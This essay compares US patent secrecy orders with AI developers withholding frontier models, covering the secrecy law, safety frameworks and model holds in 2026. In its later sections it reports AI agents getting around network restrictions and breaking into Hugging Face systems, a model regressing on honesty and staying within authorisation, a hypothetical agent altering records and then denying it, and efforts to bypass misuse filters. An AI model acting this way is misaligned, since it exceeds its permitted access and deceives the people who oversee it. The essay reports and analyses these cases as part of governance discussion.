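# Governing withheld AI capabilities: lessons from patent secrecy orders

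## What a secrecy order is and what it means to withhold an AI model

A patent secrecy order is a US government order that forbids an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application and keeps the Patent Office from granting the patent. Government agencies ask for one when they judge that publication would harm national security, and several thousand are in force at any time. In recent years AI companies have begun what looks like a similar practice, keeping a model they have trained from general release because they decide it is too dangerous for the public. They have far less experience with such decisions than the US government, which has been making them about inventions, on and off, since the First World War.

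Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, married engineers at Detroit's water department, had an idea for confusing heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of an aircraft. The Patent Office put a secrecy order on their application in 2009, the magazine Financial Advisor reported. When the couple asked for compensation, FBI agents came to their house to make sure they understood how serious the matter was. In 2014 they sued, arguing that the secrecy law violated the Constitution. The government then lifted the order, saying the spray would suit only a few aircraft and needed cumbersome equipment.

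On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. A limited set of outside organisations also got access, for cybersecurity work only. No official had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model, and Anthropic noted that its own safety policy did not require it to do so either.

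The government stopped the Damnjanovics from getting the patent they wanted, whereas Anthropic chose to withhold its model and kept using it. Whether we can learn anything about withheld models from a century of secrecy orders depends on how much those differences matter.

### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the public gets a description of how the invention works, which anyone may use once the right expires. The right lasted 17 years at the time of *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a study of invention secrecy by the House Committee on Government Operations. The economist Daniel Gross traces the principle of this exchange to the Patent Act of 1790. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that US law requires the description to be detailed enough for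 a person of ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention.

A patent must describe an invention in enough detail for others skilled in the field to make it. This disclosure is the purpose of the system for most inventions, but it is a problem for weapons because any foreign army can read the instructions.

A secrecy order suspends the patent exchange, in which the public gets a description of the invention and the inventor gets an exclusive right. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents orders secrecy and withholds both the publication of the application and the grant of the patent.

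A secrecy order mainly restrains the inventor's own speech. The Patent Office already keeps a new application confidential for a time, but an ordinary applicant may discuss the invention with anyone. An applicant under a secrecy order who does so risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

A secrecy order suspends the exchange of a public description for a patent, but the exchange can still go through later. In November 1963 the Patent Office imposed an order on an application from Conductron, a Michigan company that made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 military aircraft. The order stayed in force until February 1975, and the patent issued a year after that, so the public got the description more than twelve years after the order was imposed.

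### From a war power to a permanent one

In October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War, Congress first allowed the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret if publishing it might help the enemy. The Commissioner could do this only during a war, and the secrecy had to end when that war ended.

Congress revived the power in July 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, and loosened its conditions. The country no longer had to be at war, and the Commissioner could withhold a patent for as long as he thought the national interest required. A 1942 act extended the authority for the duration of the war. The Patent Office issued more than 11,000 orders in those years, by Gross's count, and cancelled most of them when the fighting stopped.

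It did not cancel all of them, and by 1951 the rest were in legal danger because they depended on a state of war that still existed legally, and the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan. According to Nestor, the treaty would have forced disclosure of the secret applications. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb and the Korean War had begun. Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made the temporary power permanent on the argument that people also invent things useful in war during peacetime. The Act remains the law today.

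That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't establish how much secrecy a country at peace should accept, and the House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that Congress had never addressed the point. The Act did limit each order to one year, and an agency that wanted another year had to decide again that the national interest required it. But Congress made an exception for national emergencies, during which orders stayed in force without renewal, and President Truman had declared an emergency in December 1950. It remained in effect for decades, so agencies did not have to make the yearly decision until March 1979.

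The system is now fairly stable in size. Nestor calculates that over five recent years an average of about 6,115 orders were in effect, with about 15 new ones a year on private inventors. Officials call these "John Doe" orders, meaning that the inventor made the invention privately and the government has no property interest in it. The Damnjanovics were in this category. The number of new John Doe orders varies a good deal from year to year. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the Patent Office's figures, counted 43 among the 85 new orders in fiscal year 2018.

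### What a developer can withhold

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer models as the field advances. The frontier models discussed here are mostly large language models. A developer trains such a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant. This training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

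Withholding an AI model is a blunter act than withholding a patent, because developers do not install a model's abilities one at a time. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its programme for outside security partners, attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws to its broader skill with software. A model that understands complex code well enough to change it can also see where the code is weak. A secrecy order on a missile decoy suppresses only that invention, but a company that holds back a frontier model because of its hacking ability also holds back whatever help the model would have given with accounting software or protein design.

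Partly for that reason, developers have found ways to withhold some things and share others. "Not releasing" a model can mean keeping back one or more of four separate things.

Most companies that sell access to frontier models never release the weights, even for models that millions of people use. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers from a model running on machines that the company or a cloud provider controls. Some developers do publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, because other people have copies.

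A developer can withhold a model by limiting who may send it requests. It can allow nobody, only its own staff, or a list of chosen outsiders. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to its staff and to outside partners. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

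**One dangerous capability.** A developer can open a model to everyone and block only some uses of it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners, and its announcement described them as the same underlying model. A set of filters separates them. On Fable 5, separate AI systems screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows that the company kept this arrangement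 for the next version.

A developer can also retrain the model to refuse certain requests or lose the relevant knowledge. A filter is quicker to adjust, but it leaves the capability in place, and people will try to get around it. Contestants in a prize contest spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get around Fable 5's filters and found no general method. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible.

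A developer can release a discovery made with an AI model while withholding the model itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. That proof is now public. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and releasing discoveries of this kind calls for more caution because a description of an unrepaired flaw is useful even to an attacker without AI.

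A discovery of that kind is the closest thing in AI to a secret patent application, because it is also a piece of writing that a skilled reader could act on. The lessons from secrecy orders should therefore carry over most easily here. Weights, access and filters have no obvious counterpart in patent law.

### Three differences

The most visible difference is that a secrecy order binds an inventor whether or not they consent, while most AI withholding is the developer's own choice.

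The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the inventor is not typically unwilling. Most orders fall on inventions by government employees or contractors. The House Committee on Government Operations found that 200 of the 243 orders the Patent Office issued in 1979 concerned applications that already carried security classification markings when they arrived. Some companies proposed secrecy themselves. In February 1943, Bell Telephone Laboratories wrote to the Patent Office to suggest that it consider withdrawing one of Bell's own patents, due to issue within weeks, and making it secret.

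Bell could not change its mind afterwards, because only the government can lift a secrecy order. A company that withholds its own AI model can release it whenever it judges the safeguards good enough. Officials also lean towards withholding, while companies lean towards release. An army lawyer reasoned in 1941 that one patent issued by mistake might do more harm than a hundred applications held without need, and an official who thinks that way will withhold too much. Companies have customers waiting, and employees of frontier AI companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

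A second difference is that a patent application is a description, while a model does work. In 1950, the Navy's chief patent lawyer illustrated the distinction to Congress with a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. He testified that he could give anyone a barrel of it and defy them to work out how to make it in any reasonable time. The patent application still deserved a secrecy order because it "is a book which tells the complete story."

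With AI models it is nearly the other way round. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview while keeping the model back, and no reader could build the model from them. The danger sits in the weights, and a thief who copied those would need computers but no particular skill at reconstruction. (The paint is not the only pattern among secret inventions, to be fair. The military classified Conductron's tiles themselves, apparently because a laboratory could have learned too much from a sample, and by 1970 the company had 27,000 pounds of classified scrap waiting for destruction.)

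Unlike a patent application, a withheld model in use inside a company also acts, writing code and running commands on that company's systems. Anthropic was worried enough about this to hold a 24-hour review before giving its staff wide access to Mythos Preview. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a company spokesperson told Mills, who also reported that unreleased models had been behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. Secrecy orders offer little guidance on that risk because they deal only with what outsiders might learn.

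An inventor under a secrecy order can seldom exploit the invention. In a 1958 appeals court opinion on the Act, Judge Waterman attributed this to the lack of a patent, since the inventor has nothing to exploit until the need for secrecy ends. A developer that withholds an AI model, by contrast, can keep using it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of Mythos Preview acting against its developer's intentions, describes heavy use of the model inside the company for coding, research and training other models.

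Defence contractors are again the exception on the patent side. Conductron sold its tiles for the F-111 while the secrecy order was in force. An official noted in 1943 that many owners of secret applications were presumably collecting royalties, and that secrecy could lengthen their monopoly because a patent's term did not start until the patent issued. Such contractors resemble an AI company much more than the Damnjanovics do. But Conductron complained that it could not tell most engineers in government and industry that the material existed, so it lost any other customers it might have found.

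An AI company that withholds a model also gives up sales, but it keeps a tool that its competitors and the public lack and that can help it build the next model. An inventor like Budimir Damnjanovic had every reason to press for an end to secrecy, while an AI developer has reasons both to release a model and to withhold it. According to Mills, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have been debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use only.

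## How a patent secrecy order is imposed

The Damnjanovics came under a secrecy order because they applied for a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) first screens an application like theirs, and defence agencies then review it. If one of those agencies finds that disclosure would do harm, the USPTO issues the order. The rules are in sections 181 to 188 of title 35 of the U.S. Code, in a set of regulations, and in *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual for examiners.

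### Screening

A unit called Licensing and Review screens every application on arrival, including the provisional ones that inventors file to secure an early date. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership*, the patent examiners' union and a union of weather service employees said that 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening and spend little more than two minutes on each application. In October 2025 the two unions asked a federal court to block executive orders that had taken away their bargaining rights on national security grounds. At the unions' figure of 600,000 applications a year, two minutes each comes to 20,000 hours, or about 800 hours per screener.

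The screeners work from the Patent Security Category Review List, which names kinds of technology that may need closer review. The latest public edition dates from 1971. It includes chemical warfare agents and noise devices for psychological warfare. But Nestor also found inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators on the list, and *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) adds computer-aided design and the rapid production of photographic prints. People who requested later editions received almost entirely redacted pages.

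A broad list makes some sense at this stage. A screener who refers too many applications costs the applicants some delay, while one who refers too few may let a weapon design into print. And a place on the list does not mean that the government will suppress the invention. De Rassenfosse and colleagues identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had once been under secrecy orders. The most common categories included radar, explosives and antennas, much as one would guess. (Their sample contains only inventions whose orders the government later lifted, so the ones that are still secret could look different.)

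The inventor, though, has no way to anticipate any of this. The standard application form has a box about secrecy orders and cites a regulation, but Nestor points out that neither explains what might count as a threat to national security. She doubts that the inventor of a new inflatable raft in the 1970s would have known that officials might review it.

Every examiner must also report sensitive material found after the first screening, for instance in an amendment, and no patent can issue until Licensing and Review has cleared the application. The Patent Office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing. If a security review is under way, the office does not publish the application until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later.

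### Who judges and who issues the order

If the screener thinks that publishing the application might harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must make it available to the Secretary of Defense, the Department of Energy, which has taken over the role of the Atomic Energy Commission, and any other agency the President has designated. President George W. Bush added the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Within the Defense Department, the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) handles these applications. DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews* describes a web-based system through which its staff send each application to the armed services and defence agencies, collect their answers and return a single recommendation.

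If an agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, it notifies the Commissioner, who under the U.S. Code "shall order" secrecy. The USPTO treats this as mandatory. *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), a statement it prepared for a federal paperwork review, says the Commissioner "must issue" the order. In its answers to applicants' questions, the USPTO says that Licensing and Review does not determine whether an order is necessary, and that the Office has very limited authority to end a review. The defence agency also decides petitions to lift an order.

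The Commissioner issues the order, but a defence agency decides whether it is needed. The work is divided this way because patent examiners are poorly placed to judge whether a new antenna would help a foreign navy, and defence agencies could not read half a million applications a year.

The Act also gives private inventors a little protection, because it gives the agencies no general right to browse private applications. They see only the ones that the Commissioner thinks might be harmful to disclose. The Patent Office can therefore end the matter by not referring an application, but it has almost no power after a referral.

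No one in this process has to weigh the benefits of disclosure against the harm. The agency has to decide only whether disclosure would harm national security, and the Patent Office cannot argue that publication would do more good than harm, although publishing inventions is a large part of its job. One agency's finding is enough, even if the others see no danger. An official as cautious as the army lawyer of 1941 meets no opposition at this stage. In principle, the inventor's right to claim compensation from the agency under section 183 might make officials consider the cost of an order, but the inventor cannot claim until the application is otherwise ready for a patent.

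### When the government has a stake in the invention

Under section 181, the test is looser when the government has a property interest in the invention. The head of the interested agency then needs only to think that disclosure *might* be detrimental. For a private invention, the Commissioner can refer the application if disclosure *might* be detrimental, but an order requires the agency to find that it *would* be. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a 2010 Defense Department directive makes the same distinction and treats the government as having an interest if it owns the invention or supported its development.

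Section 181 gives no reason for the difference, but the likely reason is ownership. An agency that restricts an invention it owns or paid for is mostly restricting itself, or a contractor who took the job knowing the work could be secret, whereas the Damnjanovics had not agreed to any such condition.

The agency is also likely to know beforehand about inventions it funded. *The Invention Secrecy Act* (Locke, 2019) explains that anyone who invents something with federal funding must report it to the funding agency before applying for a patent, so in theory the agency can spot a problem before the Patent Office does. If an application arrives with classification markings, the applicant, who may be a defence contractor, must either ask the agency for a secrecy order or get the material declassified, and may lose the application by doing neither.

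It is hard to say how much the stricter "would be" test protects private inventors. The test depends on the agency's own opinion, and neither section 181 nor the 2010 directive defines "detrimental." The Patent Office's regulation on secrecy orders does not distinguish between the two tests, since it uses "would be" for every order.

### What the order forbids

The Patent Office mails the order to each inventor and to their attorney. From then on, none of them may disclose the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, including their own employees, unless the order allows it or the Commissioner gives written permission. Some of the three types of order allow sharing with approved people. The order covers the invention as well as the application, so describing the invention in a journal article or sales brochure would also violate it. The order also applies to any other application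 that contains a significant part of the same material.

If a US citizen in the United States learned of the invention before the order, the inventor must also promptly tell that person about the order and the penalties. If a foreign national learned of it, the inventor must not mention the order to that person, and must instead send the Patent Office the person's name and address and the date of the disclosure. The manual does not explain this rule, but presumably telling a foreign national about the order would draw attention to the invention.

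The Patent Office deletes the application from its electronic files, converts it to paper and stores it in a locked vault. An examiner with a security clearance continues to examine it as usual until the secrecy order is the only thing preventing the inventor from getting a patent, and the case then stops.

Under section 186, someone who knowingly and wilfully breaks the order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned under section 182, in which case the inventor loses both the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention. Section 187 exempts officials acting within their authority from these prohibitions and penalties, and section 188 allows the agencies to write their own rules for carrying out the Act.

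### Filing abroad

Section 184 prevents inventors from avoiding the screeners by applying in another country first. Nobody may file abroad for a patent on an invention made in the United States until six months after filing a US application, unless the Patent Office grants a licence. This rule applies regardless of the inventor's citizenship.

Every US application automatically counts as a request for this licence. Locke describes three possible outcomes. The Office usually grants the licence, often on the filing receipt. If it does nothing for six months, the applicant may file abroad without one. If it issues a secrecy order, the applicant cannot file abroad without special permission. The Office can still issue an order after the six months, but by then a foreign patent office may have a description of the invention.

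Inventors who want to file abroad before filing at home must send the USPTO a copy of the material. If it raises no security concern, they generally get a licence within three business days. The USPTO expects 6,948 of these requests a year, compared with five petitions to rescind a secrecy order.

The penalties for filing abroad without a licence apply even to inventions unrelated to defence. A toymaker who filed in Germany without a licence, a month after filing in the United States, could lose the US patent under section 185. The Patent Office can forgive an honest mistake by granting a retroactive licence if the invention was not sensitive. It expects 144 requests for these licences each year. A wilful violation is a crime with the same maximum sentence as breaking a secrecy order.

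### The numbers

In testimony to Congress, the USPTO (2026) reported about 475,233 new applications in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. This was 2% more than in 2024, when there must have been about 466,000. The unions' figure of 600,000 is higher, possibly because it includes provisional applications. The Patent Office's counts of secrecy orders appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which runs to fiscal 2024. Two numbers for 2025 come from *Your patent sucks*, a recorded talk by a patent attorney, Hansen (2026), who did not name his source.

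| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | about 466,000 | about 475,000 |
| Referrals to agencies | no published count | no published count |
| New secrecy orders | 356 | not in the series |
| John Doe orders among them | 0 | 18, according to Hansen |
| Orders in force | 6,471 | 6,543, according to Hansen |

Hansen's total is plausible. It would mean that new orders outnumbered rescissions by 72, against 316 the year before.

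The missing row, the count of referrals, matters more than the uncertain ones. Without it, nobody outside the government can tell whether the agencies approve nearly all of the Patent Office's referrals or almost none, so outsiders can't check whether "would be detrimental" is a demanding test in practice.

The unions told the court that only about 50 applications a year end in a secrecy order, but the number is usually higher. The Federation of American Scientists' current table and an older copy together show 95, 121, 132, 85, 88, 45, 61, 87, 125 and 356 new orders for fiscal years 2015 to 2024. The average is about 120, and only 2020 and 2021 fit "about 50." The unions most likely used a figure from those two years. They wanted to show that security work is a minor part of the Office's business, so they had little reason to look for a higher figure. Their point still holds, because even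 in 2024 only about one application in 1,300 ended in an order.

The 2024 jump came mostly from the Navy, which sponsored 168 of the new orders, and the Air Force, which sponsored 113. Orders of the type meant for classified material rose from 8 to 94. The Patent Office gave no explanation with its figures.

The John Doe counts are even stranger, at 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0 over the five years to 2024. The average of 15 a year is a poor guide to any single year. Private inventors probably did not change what they were inventing that quickly, so some of the variation may come from how officials classify the orders.

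The number in force keeps growing because the government lifts so few. Over those same five years it imposed 674 orders and rescinded 81.

### Whether AI has a gate like this

Twenty-five part-time screeners can cover the whole country because inventors come to them. Locke describes the Patent Office as a funnel through which the government can learn about new technologies before the public does. Inventors apply there because no other office grants U.S. patents, and section 184 stops them from applying to a foreign office first.

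Even for inventions, the screening has gaps. As Locke notes, only inventors who want a patent have to show the Office anything, so screeners never see a process that a company keeps as a trade secret. US law also lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply, and Nestor argues that Congress weakened secrecy orders when it widened the exceptions for early disclosure in a reform that took effect in 2013. This second gap is probably smaller than it looks, because most other countries refuse a patent on anything already public, and inventors who know this tend to file before they disclose.

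AI developers face no government screening as broad as that for patent applications. A company can sell access to a model without patenting it, so it doesn't have to file an application that the government would screen. Anthropic itself judged the danger of Mythos Preview.

A screening system for AI would be easier to set up in one respect, because only a few companies can train a frontier model. Officials would have to watch a handful of developers instead of screening 475,000 applications. But they could not learn what a model can do by reading a description for two minutes. Someone has to run and test the model, and by then its developer may already be using it.

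A screener could at least read a discovery made with AI, but the people who make these discoveries often have no reason to apply for a patent. Nobody can patent a mathematical proof, and someone who finds a flaw in an operating system will want to report it, sell it or use it. In both cases, the first screener is whoever ran the model. For an unreleased model, that is usually the company that trained it.

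## How AI companies decide to hold a model back

When OpenAI first held a model back for safety reasons, it had no published rules for doing so. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a short prompt into several plausible paragraphs, and released only a small version of it. OpenAI said people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in stages while watching for misuse, and published the weights of the full model that November. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, and some researchers thought even then that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger.

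The large developers have since written safety frameworks, published rules that set out what safeguards each capability requires and who decides. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. These frameworks do for models roughly what section 181 does for inventions, except that each company writes its own rules, applies them to its own models and can change them.

### Tests and thresholds

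Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for three capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. The framework covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting useful flaws automatically. One way a model can count as Critical is by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical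 model, its rules require it to halt further development.

OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and decides beforehand which scores would be worrying. It runs them on a version of the model that refuses almost nothing and has the best available tools, because a determined attacker would have tools and would try to get past the refusals. If the committee in charge wants more evidence, it can ask for slower work such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats even a thorough result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to draw it out. The committee makes an overall judgement rather than relying on a high score alone.

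The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon, and the higher one if it can stand in for the few experts able to develop a new type. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, including AI research. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which probably explains how Anthropic could restrict Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and still say that the policy did not require the restriction.

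The research threshold shows how much judgement these rules involve. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 a year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods, their total gain would be a factor of 9 in a normal year and 81 (9 × 9) at double speed. But the normal rate is partly the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic has revised this definition twice in 2026 and admits that it is hard to make precise.

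Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) no longer obliges the company to stop when a model crosses a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

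Anthropic still promises to delay models that cross the research threshold in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong case that its models are safe, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. In either case, a pause would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than usual, because its rivals would be either well behind or holding themselves to a high standard too. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

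Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse, for AI research, and for models that might undermine human control. If a model reaches one of these levels, a governance body inside the company must judge the written argument for the model's safety adequate before general release.

### Who recommends and who signs

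OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Staff give it a report on what the model can do and, where necessary, a second report on the safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose stronger safeguards. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. OpenAI says its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

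The Safety Advisory Group is in a much weaker position than a defence agency, whose finding of harm binds the Commissioner of Patents. If the group finds that a release would do harm, the CEO, who also answers for the company's revenue, can reject the finding.

Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. Both must approve, and Anthropic does not specify what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report themselves if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that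 other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. This extra check makes sense because almost any company in a race could persuade itself of that argument.

The frameworks give no independent outsider a veto. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and finds that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It contrasts this with a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly gives its safety staff that power, although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may come close. The paper adds that an unused and untested power to stop is only a claim, so the cases in which companies did stop are worth examining.

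### OpenAI's highest threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time. Over the summer, AI agents in its internal evaluations had got around network restrictions and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, disclosed that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company confirmed the rating two weeks later in *Path to Astra*.

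The framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI took the more limited steps of pausing certain frontier training, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and adding monitoring. The monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework, and by September 1 it was describing the stronger safeguards it would use when releasing Astra.

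This wasn't necessarily a breach. The halt was always meant to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, and in 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But the model came before the update, so OpenAI was setting the standard for Critical models while preparing to release one. A defence agency, by contrast, can't change section 181 itself and has to ask Congress to do it.

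OpenAI had also changed its release rules before. Fortune (2025) noted that the company had previously said it would release no model presenting more than a "medium risk," a commitment it replaced in April 2025. Such changes can be reasonable, because early rules are often clumsy and the technology changes quickly. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves a rule or weakens it when the company making it has a product waiting for release.

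On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the check earlier. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

### Three holds in the autumn of 2026

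The same day, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authorisation. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

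Customers want persistence from an AI agent that works for hours without supervision. But an agent that keeps trying after hitting an obstacle may also try things nobody permitted, such as using a password it finds. So a single change in training could well have made the model both more useful and harder to trust.

Two days later, on September 30, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public "for now" and give access to a restricted group (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google chose a partial release, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, rather than stopping the launch as OpenAI had.

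Anthropic's hold was wider because it applied to a class of models rather than one product. On November 30, its CEO, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He said it did so because its misuse classifiers, filters like those it had put on Claude Fable 5, were not yet good enough for more capable models. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

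In the same essay Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described this as a delay to the model's release, but pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so there was no finished model to withhold. Compared with secrecy orders, the delay is more like an inventor postponing experiments than keeping the results secret.

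### Dangerous users and unreliable models

Companies gave two kinds of reason for these decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and Anthropic's worry about its classifiers was also about misuse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model itself might do, even for a user with good intentions.

OpenAI's framework lists different safeguards for malicious users and for models that misbehave. Against malicious users, a company can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests or give access only to people it trusts. Against a model that misbehaves, it can limit the model's permissions, have people or other AI systems supervise its actions, or show that the model follows instructions reliably. Choosing trustworthy users appears only on the first list. It would not protect a trustworthy hospital if its AI agent altered records without permission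 and then reported that it had not.

Restricting access therefore protects much better against misuse than against unreliability. Keeping a model inside the company has the same limitation, because the model can still act on the company's own systems. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before it uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. The Hugging Face break-in showed why such safeguards are needed, since no human directed the individual steps.

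Secrecy orders deal only with misuse, so a defect in an invention counts in favour of publishing it, as it did with the Damnjanovics' missile decoy. An AI company, however, may hold a model back because of a defect.

Product safety offers a closer parallel. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments from academics, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might be dangerous to publish, but a carmaker can describe a brake fault without helping anyone cause crashes. So a company that withholds an unreliable model usually has less excuse for being vague about the reason. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not publicly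 defined what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation.

Unreliability is also harder to test for. Testers can find out whether a model is able to write a working cyberattack by giving it every advantage. To find out whether it will exceed its instructions, they have to anticipate the situations in which it might, and Barez warned that testing cannot cover everything a model might do in a new situation. He added that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. Baronchelli pointed out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict.

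### The developer as judge

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most about their models. OpenAI's researchers could compare GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor before any outsider had used it. Developers can also act quickly, without waiting for an agency's answer. And they can consider the benefits of release, which nobody in the secrecy order process has to do. Anthropic commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

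Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition can encourage caution. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, and the holds of 2026 are consistent with it. But it is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field.

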